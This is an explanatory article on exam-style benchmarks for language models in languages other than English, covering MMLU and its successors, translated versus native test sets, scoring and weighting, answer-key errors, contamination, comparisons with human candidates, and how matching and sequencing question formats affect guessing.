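# Exam-style benchmarks for language models in languages other than English: question types, subjects and regional content

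## What an exam-style benchmark is and what its score reports

An exam-style benchmark is a fixed set of exam questions used to test a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce language. Researchers count how many questions the model answers correctly. The questions come from school-leaving papers, university entrance tests, licensing exams for doctors and drivers, and civil-service recruitment exams. Since 2020 researchers have relied heavily on such benchmarks to compare what models know, first in English and then in dozens of other languages.

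Most of these benchmarks use multiple choice because a computer can mark it. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) chose it because written answers are hard to grade and the field has no standard measure of their quality. One of their high-school mathematics questions asks how many numbers are in the list from 25 to 100 and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23. An *item* is a question with its answer options and its *key*, the answer that counts as correct. The key here is 76, and a model that simply subtracts 25 from 100 would wrongly choose 75.

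### Accuracy and the chance level

*Accuracy* is the share of items on which the model's answer matches the key. The *chance level* is the accuracy expected from blind guessing, which is 25% when every item has four options. Weak models can score at about this level. In *LLMzSzŁ*, Jassem, Ciesiółka and colleagues (2025) tested open models on almost 19,000 questions from Polish national exams. Models with fewer than three billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) generally scored about 25%.

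Scores above that floor can be used to estimate the share of answers a model knows. If a model knows the correct answer to a share *p* of the items and guesses blindly among the four options on the rest, its expected accuracy is *p* + (1 − *p*)/4. The largest version of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested in 2020, scored 43.9%, which corresponds to a *p* of about 25%. This estimate is rough because real models seldom guess blindly on every item they don't know, since partial knowledge lets them rule out an option or two.

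Accuracy can also fall below the chance level, usually because of how answers are marked. Hendrycks and colleagues took whichever of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability, so every item received an answer. Several commercial models do not expose those probabilities, so *INCLUDE-2.0*, a benchmark of local exam questions in 91 languages, asks the model to write out the letter. Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this mixes knowledge with the ability to follow an instruction. That ability can affect the score more than knowledge does. *URDUMMLU* (Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) counts an unreadable answer as wrong. On its Urdu items, BLOOMZ-3B, a small multilingual model, scored 28.7% with English instructions and 7.4% with Urdu instructions, because 74.2% of its answers in the second run were unreadable. *JMMMU* (Onohara, Miyai and colleagues,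 2024), a Japanese benchmark of questions about images, replaces an unreadable answer with a random option. Under that rule, BLOOMZ-3B would have scored about 26% with Urdu instructions.

### MMLU, the benchmark that others copied

MMLU, published by Hendrycks and colleagues, set the pattern for exam-style benchmarks. It has 15,908 four-option questions in English, covering 57 subjects. Students gathered the questions from free sources on the web, including practice questions for the United States Medical Licensing Examination and for the Graduate Record Examination, which American universities use in postgraduate admissions. Some subjects appear at several levels, such as "High School Psychology" and "Professional Psychology". The subjects fall into four groups: humanities, social science, STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and a remainder that includes medicine and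 business.

Online workers without special training scored 34.5% on MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of real test-takers where data existed and educated guesses elsewhere. The largest GPT-3 model's scores ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry, which is barely better than guessing. Later benchmarks kept the four options, the long list of subjects in a few groups and the single headline percentage. Many also adapted the name, including CMMLU for Chinese, KMMLU for Korean, ArabicMMLU and TurkishMMLU.

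MMLU no longer separates the strongest models. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes it as dominant through 2023, after which leading models consistently scored above 90%. In August 2026, *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) found no MMLU score for any of the four frontier models it examined, which included GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. The Indian model Sarvam-105B has a reported score of 90.6%, slightly above the old estimate for experts. Developers still publish scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, but Claude Opus 5 has reached 91.6% on that test too.

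Faulty items also make scores harder to interpret. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) cites MMLU-Redux, in which experts rechecked MMLU items and found some wrong or ambiguous. It also cites experiments on multiple-choice benchmarks in which models sometimes picked the keyed answer without seeing the question. Near the top of the scale, a one-point gain may therefore reflect agreement with a faulty answer key.

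### Three ways to make a benchmark in another language

Developers can build a benchmark like MMLU in another language by translating the English questions, collecting exams that people in the country already take, or doing both.

A *translated benchmark* has the great advantage that every language gets the same items. For *MuBench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to translate MMLU and eleven other English benchmarks, producing a set of 3.9 million items that covers 61 languages. They argue that benchmarks collected separately in each language cannot support a fair comparison across languages, and that relying on manual annotation keeps such benchmarks from expanding to languages with few digital resources. Their procedure translates each item back into English and grades how much of the meaning survived. An item that fails in one language is removed from all of them, so that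 every language keeps the same items. Together with the removal of culturally sensitive items, this cut the MMLU portion by about 12%.

A translated benchmark counts translation errors as the model's errors. *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks* (Plaza, Melero and colleagues, 2024) machine-translated parts of MMLU into Spanish and traced a significant fraction of the failed items to translation mistakes. Even a good translation can leave content that is irrelevant to the people the new test is meant for. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), which deals with the German public sector, points out that translating a US civics test into German does not make it more relevant to a German civil servant.

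A *native benchmark*, such as one collected from local exams, consists of items originally written in the language under test. Tabassum and colleagues built one for Urdu, which more than 230 million people speak, using 26,389 items from Urdu question banks on the web and Pakistani secondary-school papers. They argue that translated benchmarks cover only part of what Urdu-medium schools teach, which includes Urdu literature, local history and religious studies.

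Jassem and colleagues took all their Polish papers from one national exam board partly because a single authoritative source reduces duplicates and wrong answer keys. Another reason was that the papers are dated, so a tester can keep only the questions that appeared after a model's release, which cannot have been in its training data. They still found an error when they looked at questions where a model gave the official key a very low probability. In a 2018 vehicle-maintenance exam, the official answer wrongly said that a loyalty programme was restricted to "insolvent" customers instead of "strategic" ones.

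Scores on native benchmarks cannot be compared between languages. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025), which presents 2,278 questions written by Indian experts across 12 languages, warns that a higher score in Tamil than in Bengali does not mean the model's Tamil is better, because the questions differ from language to language.

A benchmark can also combine translated and newly written questions to try to keep the advantages of both. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) built JMMLU this way for *Should We Respect LLMs?*, a study of polite and rude prompts that needed a Japanese test. Translators worked through up to 150 questions from each MMLU subject and removed those that were irrelevant in Japan or at odds with Japanese culture. Teachers from two cram schools then wrote new questions on subjects such as civics and Japanese history. JMMLU has 7,536 questions in 56 subjects.

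Onohara and colleagues separate translated questions from new ones in their image-based test. The 720 translated questions cover subjects that differ little between countries and allow a one-to-one comparison with English. When adapting prices, the researchers converted each dollar to 100 yen to keep the arithmetic simple. The 600 new questions cover Japanese art, heritage and history, and world history as Japanese textbooks present it. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) assembles a similar pair of sets for 13 languages from existing benchmarks. It also includes English translations of the local questions, so that models can be tested on the same question in both languages. Romanou and colleagues provide English translations of every question in INCLUDE-2.0 for the same purpose.

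### Constructs and averages

Each route suits a different *construct*, the testing term for the ability or knowledge a test is meant to measure. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure how well a model understands real-world text across many fields. Translating their test makes the construct less clear. In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) note that a score on MMLU in Estonian or Swedish could reflect command of the language, general knowledge or familiarity with local matters. More broadly, Dalerci and colleagues cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks which found that, overall, they do poorly at measuring what their makers claim.

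The headline percentage also depends on how the builder adds up the items. In a *question-weighted average* every item counts equally. In a *subject-weighted average* every subject counts equally, whatever its number of items. Take an invented benchmark with 80 items in physics and 20 in local literature:

| | Physics (80 items) | Local literature (20 items) | Question-weighted average | Subject-weighted average |
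|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 right (90%) | 6 right (30%) | 78% | 60% |
| Model B | 64 right (80%) | 12 right (60%) | 76% | 70% |

Model A wins by two points on the first average and loses by ten on the second. Both averages are valid. The first measures performance on this set of questions, four fifths of which are physics, while the second gives literature half the weight.

Published scores also depend on the weighting. Tabassum and colleagues report an overall score of 82.45% for the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash with English instructions, and their item counts per domain reproduce that score exactly if every item has equal weight. Weighting their five broad domains equally would give 86.6%. The published score is lower because the humanities, the model's weakest domain at 68.8%, supply 42% of the items. In benchmarks that span many languages, the score also depends on how the languages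 are weighted. The main results of Romanou and colleagues give each language the same weight, however many items it contributes.

### Three claims that people draw from a score

The simplest claim is that one model beats another. It is supported only if both models answer the same items under the same conditions and the gap is too large to be explained by luck in the choice of items. On the Urdu benchmark, Gemini-3.5-Flash scored just over 90% and none of the other 29 models scored above 85%. With 26,389 items the margin of error is less than half a point, so that lead is secure for this set of questions. By contrast, the Estonian part of the original INCLUDE, which Thellmann and colleagues used, has only 224 items, so a score of 70% has a margin of error of about six points either way.

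Test conditions can also differ unintentionally between runs. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 69.5% with English instructions and 75.3% with Urdu ones, but its extended reasoning mode was on only in the Urdu run. Tabassum and colleagues rightly exclude the score difference from their conclusions about the language of instructions.

A second claim is that a model handles a language, and the evidence for it is a comparison of scores on the same questions in two languages. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a documentation page for developers, gives scores on Global-MMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages, as a percentage of the same model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.8% in Spanish and 98.5% in Yoruba, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 87.0% in Yoruba. Each score leaves out blocked or unanswered questions, up to 1.7% of the total. That is more than Fable 5.2's largest gap in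 any listed language, so its small gaps are weaker evidence than Haiku 5.5's 13-point shortfall. Because a model answers by picking a letter, even a score equal to its English one would not show that it can write Yoruba.

An overall score, even on a native benchmark, is close to useless as evidence that a model knows a region's laws, books, customs and past. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 97.4% of the STEM items in Urdu correctly, but subjects like physics are the same everywhere. Its 68.8% on the humanities is far more relevant because those items include Urdu literature and Islamic studies. Benchmarks written by native speakers also differ in how much local knowledge they require. Thellmann and colleagues compared two that Swedes had written in Swedish. In Skolprov, which draws on university entrance and licensing exams, 14.3% of the items required culturally specific knowledge, compared with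 97.8% in SwedishFacts, a set of questions on Swedish people and events. Evidence of regional knowledge has to come from a separate score on items whose answers depend on the place.

Three choices that the builder makes before any model runs largely determine which of these claims a benchmark can support. The first is the question types. Besides plain multiple choice, exams use matching (which listed pairing of two columns is correct), assertion-reason (whether each of two statements is true and, in some versions, whether the second explains the first) and sequencing (which listed order of events, works or steps is correct). The second is the subject scheme, which sorts the items into subjects and broader groups and so determines which categories a subject-weighted average combines. The third is the regional content, which ranges from speed limits and voting ages to folk instruments and local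 poets who appear on a school syllabus but almost nowhere in English.

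## From exam papers to a benchmark

Benchmark builders who use local exams choose the exams and years, turn page images of the official papers into text, attach an answer key to each question and discard any questions that a script cannot mark. Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues (2025) followed these steps for the 17,275 Hindi questions in *ParamBench*. Most come from the 2012 to 2018 papers of UGC-NET, the national qualifying test for teaching in Indian universities and colleges or starting a PhD. The rest come from the 2011 to 2024 preliminary papers of India's civil-service exam, which the Union Public Service Commission (UPSC) runs.

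Candidates can sit UGC-NET in about 85 subjects. Maheshwari and colleagues wanted those tied to Indian knowledge, such as archaeology, yoga, law and Rabindra Sangeet (the songs of the Bengali poet Rabindranath Tagore). They left out the others because existing Indian benchmarks partly cover them. But the final 21 subjects also include more general ones, such as psychology, economics and education, which is the largest with 1,199 items. Gemma3-27B, the best of the 16 open models they tested, scored 65.1% on education, 36.3% on music and 56.4% overall, so the overall score depends on which subjects were selected.

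### What the exam board has already decided

Benchmark builders can choose which exam papers to use, but they can't control what the examiners put in them. *INDICPARAM* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses the language papers of UGC-NET for a companion set of 13,207 questions, mostly in eleven languages with little text online, such as Bodo, Santali and Dogri. One Sanskrit question asks which of the Vedas, the oldest Hindu scriptures, the Kaushitaki Upanishad belongs to. The correct answer is the Rigveda, which a candidate could know from studying the text or from memorising a list.

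School papers can lean heavily towards questions of this kind. *When Question Papers Reveal More Than Answers* (Bhaduri, 2026) describes a workshop held by PARAKH, India's national body for school assessment, where teachers sorted the questions in their own state boards' past papers. Nearly 90% fell under "Awareness", a category that covers understanding as well as memory, but most of those asked pupils to reproduce a definition or give a simple example from the textbook. These results come from one workshop and may not hold for every board. *Balanced Question Papers* (Bhaduri, 2026) reports that some state boards rely very largely on recall while others set more analytical tasks.

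If exam papers reward recall, a benchmark made from them will too, however carefully they are transcribed. A language model trained on a large share of the web's text is likely to be good at recall.

### From page to text

The exam papers come as PDF files. Some contain only page images, and most UGC-NET papers have two columns, so software has to recognise the characters and put the lines in the right order. For ParamBench, four annotators corrected the output by hand and restored missing diacritics. Diacritics matter in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, because they mark vowels. The words *din* (day) and *dīn* (poor) differ only in their vowel sign. A subject expert then reviewed the grammar, formatting and answer keys, and a script checked that each item had exactly four options, one correct answer and no empty fields.

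Recognition software works better on some scripts than on others. For IndicParam, Maheshwari and colleagues used one tool for Devanagari and, after comparing several, another for Gujarati and Odia, where experts still had to correct many more mistakes. They then audited a random 5% of the corrected text and found 71 errors in 10,427 words, a word error rate of 0.68%. They call this negligible, but an item has about 16 words on average, so roughly one item in ten would contain a faulty word if the errors are spread evenly. Most of these errors will not change an answer, although one in a name or a date might. Because the paper gives a single rate, readers also can't tell whether the Gujarati and Odia items had more errors than the rest.

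Tabassum and colleagues used language models to extract UrduMMLU's exam-paper questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed page images without Urdu multiple-choice questions, and Gemini 3 Flash transcribed the rest. They told Gemini to keep any verse or quotation that a question depends on and to drop unreadable questions instead of reconstructing them. This part of the benchmark therefore holds only questions that a Gemini model could read, which might slightly favour the later Gemini model that tops the ranking.

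Benchmark builders usually drop questions that depend on a picture. Jassem and colleagues removed every Polish item that needed a picture or a chart, so their questions from vocational exams, which cover mechanics, mining and forestry, don't test skills such as reading a technical drawing. They had already skipped whole exam subjects with few single-answer questions, because these would have yielded too few questions to justify the work.

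### Where the keys come from

ParamBench and IndicParam use the official answer keys, which the builders downloaded along with the exam papers. For IndicParam, a senior reviewer compared each question and its marked answer with the original. For the Polish exams, matching answers to questions was harder than extracting the text. The exam board publishes its keys as separate files in inconsistent formats, so Jassem and colleagues had to pair questions with answers by hand for every type of exam except the vocational ones.

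The Pakistani school papers in UrduMMLU came without answer keys, so Tabassum and colleagues produced them. They recruited 17 annotators, nearly all native Urdu speakers, and gave each question to two people familiar with the subject. A question stayed only if both picked the same answer and neither expressed doubt or reported a fault. Of 17,565 questions, 14,459 passed. The annotators disagreed on 1,611, flagged 1,247 as faulty and were unsure about 243, and five had only one annotator. Removing duplicates left 12,759 items, a little under half of the benchmark. The other 13,630 came from question-bank websites that supplied answers, which annotators also verified.

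Requiring both annotators to agree makes the answer keys more reliable, but the 18% of questions rejected probably include many of the hardest, which even a well-informed person can easily get wrong. If both annotators share a misconception, the wrong answer becomes the key. The annotators' scores also can't serve as a human baseline for the models, because both annotators are right by definition on every question that was kept.

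Official answer keys can also go out of date. India replaced its 1860 Penal Code in July 2024, so the key to a 2014 law question about which section covers an offence may no longer be correct. ParamBench records the year of each question, which testers can use to look for such cases.

### Answers already online

Exam boards post their papers and keys on public websites, where anyone assembling training data can collect them. If a model has seen an item with its key, a right answer may come from memory and be poor evidence that the model knows the rest of the topic. Researchers call this *contamination*. Maheshwari and colleagues write that, as far as they know, the ParamBench questions had not appeared in earlier benchmark studies, but the papers could still have been in the models' training data. The newest UGC-NET paper in the set dates from 2018, years before the release of any model they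 tested.

Even so, the ParamBench scores suggest that memorisation was limited, at least for the open models of 2025. None of the eight larger models scored above 36% on Karnatak music, the classical music of South India, and the best of them reached 35.9% on percussion instruments. Guessing would score 25% on either subject, and models that had memorised the answer keys would have done much better. The way exam boards publish their papers may also limit memorisation. Jassem and colleagues point out that the Polish questions and answers are in separate PDF files, though they still regard contamination as a real risk.

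That protection weakens once a builder releases a clean version. IndicParam and LLMzSzŁ, the Polish set, are both on Hugging Face, a public repository for models and datasets, with each question next to its answer. Polish testers can still use exams newer than the model, but the UGC-NET part of ParamBench stops in 2018, so it can't be used this way. In UrduMMLU, a model is more likely to have seen the answers to the web half, which were published from the start. A single site supplied 41.9% of the whole benchmark.

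The obvious remedy is to keep the answers secret. In *Bilingual Evaluation of Language Models on General Knowledge in University Entrance Exams* (2024), Sánchez Salido, Morante and colleagues used 1,003 questions from the entrance course for over-25s at UNED, a Spanish distance-learning university that does not normally publish its answer keys. They tested twelve models on English translations of these questions and on 2,822 MMLU questions of a similar level. Because some of the Spanish questions have three options and others four, they rescaled accuracy so that blind guessing gives 0 and a perfect paper gives 1. The models' scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.98, out of a maximum of 1.

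Sánchez Salido and colleagues offer two possible explanations for this. Contamination may raise every model's score by about the same amount, or the private questions may have leaked indirectly, for example because examiners reuse them. A web search did find a few UNED papers with the correct answers highlighted in pen, probably from coaching academies. The correlation doesn't show which explanation is right. The models' scores on the private set ranged from 0.15 to 0.79, and with a spread that wide, scores on almost any two general tests would correlate strongly.

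The scores themselves are more informative. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.79 on the private questions and 0.78 on the MMLU ones, while the much weaker Llama-2-7B scored 0.32 and 0.13. If memorised answers had greatly inflated the MMLU results, models should have scored much lower on the private questions, but none dropped by more than 0.05. This is reassuring only if the two sets are equally difficult, and Sánchez Salido and colleagues acknowledge that the Spanish questions may be somewhat easier.

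### From a candidate's competence to a model's

Exam papers appeal to benchmark builders partly because the scores seem easy to interpret. The reasoning is that the exam measures a competence in people and the benchmark keeps the exam intact, so a model's score measures the same competence.

The claim about people is mostly sound, but it applies to a particular population. Someone who sits UGC-NET has normally studied the subject for years, and the exam tests a sample of what they have learned. If a candidate correctly answers a question about one of Tagore's songs, an examiner can infer that they probably know other things about his songs, since people seldom learn such facts in isolation. The inference is weaker when an exam mostly rewards textbook definitions, as in Bhaduri's workshop. Jassem and colleagues call it an open question how far skill at tests carries over to real life, even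 for human examinees.

Few benchmarks include the whole exam. ParamBench comes closer than most because UGC-NET consists entirely of multiple-choice papers, though ParamBench's UPSC questions come from only one stage of a longer selection process. Benchmarks leave out far more of school exams. PARAKH's model blueprint, as Bhaduri describes it, gives 20% of the marks to objective questions and 80% to written answers of various lengths, so a benchmark with only the objective questions would cover a fifth of the marks.

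Question format and marking can also change when an exam becomes a benchmark. *KCSAT-ML* (2026) pairs ten years of Korean university-entrance mathematics questions with nationwide human error rates, but models answer the questions in short-answer form, while the human error rates come from the original formats. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) applies the official Vietnamese marking rule of 2025, under which a partly correct answer earns less than a proportional share of the marks. Most benchmarks report plain accuracy, which doesn't account for such rules.

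Benchmarks often lack human results as well. Maheshwari and colleagues compare the models in ParamBench only with one another, so a reader cannot tell whether Gemma3-27B's 56.4% would beat a typical candidate or earn a pass. A single human average would not help much, because nobody sits UGC-NET in 21 subjects. Models and candidates would have to be compared separately in each subject.

Even when benchmark builders have human results, these are rarely directly comparable with model scores. On Polish school-leaving biology papers from 2015 to 2023, the best model that Jassem and colleagues tested, Mistral-Large, averaged 77.2% and pupils averaged 35.7%, but only the pupils' marks include open questions. For the vocational exams, the public data give only pass rates. On average, 82.5% of candidates passed, which means scoring at least half, while Mistral-Large answered 62.9% of the closed questions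 correctly. Because the first figure is a share of people and the second a share of questions, they don't show how the model's performance compares with the candidates'.

The Brazilian entrance exam ENEM offers a firmer baseline, with more than four million candidates in 2024. *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) compares 20 models with these candidates and finds that every model beat them in humanities, natural sciences and languages. The weakest model, GPT-4.1 Nano, fell behind them only in mathematics. If exam scores measured the same competence in models and people, all 20 models would understand Brazilian literature and history better than the typical university applicant. Few people would accept that of a model as small as GPT-4.1 Nano, which suggests that the scores don't measure the same competence in both groups.

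One problem is that models and people find different things hard. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* ranks eighteen Vietnamese exams by the average mark of the human candidates and by each model's mark, and finds no detectable agreement between the rankings. The rank correlation was 0.04 for Qwen3.5-27B and between −0.14 and 0.22 for five commercial models. Candidates found the 2025 mathematics paper the hardest, with an average of 4.78 out of 10, but Qwen3.5-27B got full marks on it. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) reports a similar mismatch for single questions, many of which are difficult for people and trivial for models. Results from Poland's lower-secondary exams were mixed. Over five years, the yearly scores of Mistral-Large rose and fell with the pupils' (a correlation of 0.93), while those of the smaller gemma-7b tended to move the opposite way (−0.70). Examiners treat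 a high mark as a sign of broad mastery because they assume that candidates who can answer the hard questions can also answer the easier ones. A model that finds different questions hard can earn the same mark as a person but have different gaps in its knowledge.

In *Testing Low-Resource Language Support in LLMs Using Language Proficiency Exams*, Lothritz and Cabot (2025) tested whether models that score higher on Luxembourgish exams also write the language better, as they should if the exams measure command of it. They gave 45 models 630 questions from the official exams of Luxembourg's national language institute, which run from beginner level (A1) to full proficiency (C2). One of the two researchers, a native speaker, had turned the open questions into multiple choice, and transcripts replaced the listening exercises. The same models then wrote headlines for 300 news articles and short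 descriptions for 300 Wikipedia articles. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated each text's grammar and its adequacy (how well it matched the original headline or description).

| Correlation of exam score with writing score | Small models (22) | Mid-sized models (15) | Large models (8) | All 45 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions, grammar | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| Descriptions, adequacy | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
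| Headlines, grammar | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Headlines, adequacy | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for, so exam scores account for between 7% and 15% of the variation in writing scores across all 45 models. The figure is so low mainly because of the mid-sized models, with 15 to 200 billion parameters. Most of them scored far below chance on the exams, yet many wrote better than models with much higher exam scores. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged under 1% on the exams, where guessing would give at least 25%, so its answers almost certainly failed on format rather than knowledge.

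Within each size group the link is stronger, though for headlines it nearly vanishes among the eight large models. The large-model results need extra caution because there are so few models and because a Claude model rated the writing of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the best exam results at most levels. Lothritz and Cabot conclude that language exams are a useful predictor, with reservations. The method fails for mid-sized models, both writing tasks are forms of summarising, and a tester should pick exam questions that suit the job, since a model that screens a forum for hate speech does not need obscure grammar. Their data support using exams to choose between models of similar size, but not crediting a model with "C1 Luxembourgish" because it did well on the C1 paper.

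Other builders respond to the objection by making narrower claims. Tabassum and colleagues say that a strong UrduMMLU score reflects competence on Pakistani secondary-school material, and that nobody should rely on it alone for high-stakes decisions about using a model. Maheshwari and colleagues concede that IndicParam leans towards academic exam style and may not represent everyday language. Jassem and colleagues suggest early in their paper that vocational exams can support hypotheses about skills such as communication and the organisation of work, but at the end they decline to draw any conclusion about real-world competence. The later position is safer, because their test has only closed questions without pictures.

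A more radical reply is to name the measured ability after the test. *Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) compares how models rank on six common benchmarks, most of them made from exam questions in English or Chinese. The rank correlations between five of them all exceed 0.7, and the study concludes that "examination ability" is a distinct capability of language models. The label is a modest and probably accurate description of what the benchmarks share. But the result leaves out the sixth benchmark, made of questions from China's national university entrance exam, so the shared ability may not extend to every exam.

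## The question types and the knowledge each requires

Exam scores partly reflect skill with question formats. Maheshwari and colleagues label each item in IndicParam and ParamBench, which use questions from Indian postgraduate exams, as one of six types: plain multiple choice, fill-in-the-blank, matching, sequencing, assertion-reason, and finding the incorrect statement. Every item has four options, so the chance level is 25% for all six types. The types differ in how many facts a candidate needs and in how many options a single fact eliminates. Two items of the same type can also differ a great deal, as the 36 examples in IndicParam's appendix show.

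### Plain multiple choice and fill-in-the-blank

A plain multiple-choice item usually requires one fact. A Sanskrit item in IndicParam asks which book of the Ramayana describes the killing of the monkey king Vali, and the answer is the Kishkindha book. A candidate who has forgotten this may still remember that the Balakanda, another of the options, covers Rama's childhood. Eliminating it leaves three options and raises the chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33%.

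On a four-option question, a candidate who knows the fact with probability 0.3 and otherwise guesses blindly has an expected accuracy of 47.5%. Applying the same probability to each fact in the other question types shows how much the options help.

Partial knowledge can also be worse than blind guessing. Another Sanskrit item asks who held that a king's council should have twelve ministers. The statement comes from the *Arthashastra*, a treatise on statecraft traditionally credited to Kautilya, who is one of the options. But in that passage Kautilya is reporting the view of the school of Manu before giving his own. Someone who recognises the book but not the passage will probably pick Kautilya.

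A fill-in-the-blank item with options is usually a plain question in a different grammatical form. In one ParamBench example given by Maheshwari and colleagues, the blank is the state that the stage performance Sakhi-Kundhei Nat comes from, and the options are Assam, Andhra Pradesh, Punjab and Odisha. Asking "Which state does it come from?" would require the same knowledge. Haladyna (2022), in *Creating multiple-choice items for testing student learning*, describes completion items without options, where the student has to produce the answer. When four options are given, the student no longer has to do that.

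Some fill-in-the-blank questions test language more than facts. A Maithili item in IndicParam removes a verb from a line of verse about Shiva and the poison. All four options have the same ending, but only the correct answer, "could have", goes naturally with the verb "digest". A good reader of Maithili could therefore answer without knowing the poem, although Maheshwari and colleagues classify the item as general knowledge.

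Carelessly written options can also hint at the answer. A philosophy item in ParamBench asks how intuitionism relates to "intuitiveness" and offers "equivalent to", "the same as", "different from" and "none of these". The first two mean nearly the same thing and only one option can be correct, so a candidate can discard both. Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez (2002), in *A review of multiple-choice item-writing guidelines for classroom assessment*, warn examiners against pairs of options that point to the correct answer.

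### Matching

Each option in a matching item pairs up all the entries of the two columns, and only the key has every pair right. In IndicParam, a Dogri item lists four books and four authors. (Dogri is a language of the Jammu region in northern India.)

| Book | Option A | Option B | Option C (key) | Option D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dogri Kavya-charcha* | Shivnath | Om Goswami | Champa Sharma | Ramnath Shastri |
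| *Parakh-padtal* | Ramnath Shastri | Shivnath | Om Goswami | Champa Sharma |
| *Dogri Sahitya da Itihas* | Champa Sharma | Ramnath Shastri | Shivnath | Om Goswami |
| *Baba Jitto* | Om Goswami | Champa Sharma | Ramnath Shastri | Shivnath |

Each row contains four different names, so knowing one pair is enough to answer. Someone who knows only that Ramnath Shastri wrote *Baba Jitto* can choose option C without having heard of the other three books. If a candidate knows each pair with probability 0.3, the chance of knowing at least one is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Blind guessing in the remaining cases adds 6 percentage points, for an expected accuracy of 82%. This kind of item is therefore much easier than a plain question about one fact, although it appears to test four.

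Most of the candidate's chance of a correct answer here comes from the options. If the exam printed only the two columns, the candidate would have to know at least three of the four pairs to be sure of the answer, since the fourth then follows. A candidate knows that many only 8% of the time. Guessing the remaining pairs would raise the chance of a correct answer to 29%.

A matching item on Indian philosophy, from IndicParam's mixed Sanskrit and English set, gives much less away.

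| Doctrine | Option A | Option B | Option C (key) | Option D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satkaryavada (an effect already exists in its cause) | Samkhya | Samkhya | Samkhya | Samkhya |
| Paramanuvada (matter consists of atoms) | Buddhists | Advaita Vedanta | Nyaya-Vaisheshika | Nyaya-Vaisheshika |
| Vivartavada (the world is an apparent change in ultimate reality) | Nyaya-Vaisheshika | Nyaya-Vaisheshika | Advaita Vedanta | Buddhists |
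| Vijnanavada (only consciousness is real) | Advaita Vedanta | Buddhists | Buddhists | Advaita Vedanta |

Every option pairs satkaryavada with the Samkhya school, so knowing that pair doesn't help. Knowing the pair for vivartavada is enough to answer the question. Knowing the pair for either paramanuvada or vijnanavada leaves two options, and knowing both leaves only the correct answer. If a model has a 0.3 probability of knowing each pair, its expected accuracy is about 60%.

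The two benchmarks together print six examples labelled as matching questions, with 24 pairs in all. Knowing a single pair is enough to answer the item for 15 of the pairs, leaves two options for eight, and eliminates no options for one. Every item has at least one pair that is enough on its own. One Santali example matches languages to language families, and a model could answer it from the very common knowledge that Bengali belongs to the Aryan family, without knowing where Malto or Munda belongs or anything about Santali literature. Six items are too few to describe the 1,185 matching items in IndicParam, but anyone with the data could repeat the count with a script, because the options are only rows of numbers.

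The 82% depends on each pair being known or unknown independently of the others. In practice, knowledge is clustered, since someone who has studied Dogri literature probably knows several of these authors and someone who hasn't probably knows none. In the extreme case, where a candidate knows all four pairs with probability 0.3 and otherwise none, expected accuracy drops to 47.5%, the same as for a plain item. The layout therefore helps most when candidates know some pairs but not others. Models may also fail to use this help, because the IndicParam prompt requires a single letter without explanation and the open models could write at most 50 tokens (short pieces of text), which leaves little room to work through the options.

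Raising the probability from 0.3 to 0.6 shows how well each layout separates a weaker candidate from a stronger one:

| Item | Each fact known with probability 0.3 | Each fact known with probability 0.6 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogri matching item | 82% | 98% | 16 |
| Sanskrit-English matching item | 60% | 86% | 26 |
| Plain multiple choice, one fact | 47.5% | 70% | 22.5 |
| Four pairs without options, with guessing | 29% | 67% | 38 |

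The Dogri layout separates the two candidates least, because even the weaker one nearly always knows at least one pair. Examiners say an item has good *discrimination* if strong candidates get it right much more often than weak ones.

Research on people offers only indirect evidence about such items. In the matching format that Haladyna recommends, one set of answers serves several questions, and each question is marked separately. One example lists Ankara, Istanbul, Izmir and Bursa and asks which is the capital, which has the most people, and so on. He writes that little research exists even on this format. He says examiners should never use items whose options are combinations, such as "1 and 2" or "1 and 3". Haladyna (1990) explains in *Advances in Item Design* that such items are usually harder than ordinary ones, discriminate less and take longer to write and answer. The National Board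 of Medical Examiners in the United States stopped using them.

The coded options of Indian matching items are also combinations, but the finding on difficulty may not apply to them. In Haladyna's combinations, a candidate judges several statements and has to recognise each one if all are true, whereas in the Dogri item recognising a single true pair is enough. The finding on discrimination fits better, since a candidate who needs only one pair to answer correctly may not know the other three.

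### Sequencing

An Odia sequencing item in IndicParam asks candidates to put four works in order of publication: *Usha*, *Chilika*, *Parvati* and *Mahayatra*. All four options put *Mahayatra* last, so knowing that it came out last doesn't help candidates choose between them. The correct order is *Usha*, *Parvati*, *Chilika*, *Mahayatra*.

Candidates don't need to know the dates for this, only which title came before which. Knowing that *Usha* came before *Chilika* leaves two options, as does knowing that *Parvati* came before *Chilika*. Knowing that *Usha* came before *Parvati* leaves three. Two comparisons are enough to identify the answer if one of them is *Parvati*–*Chilika*. If the candidate knows each comparison with probability 0.3, the expected accuracy is 47%, about the same as for a plain item.

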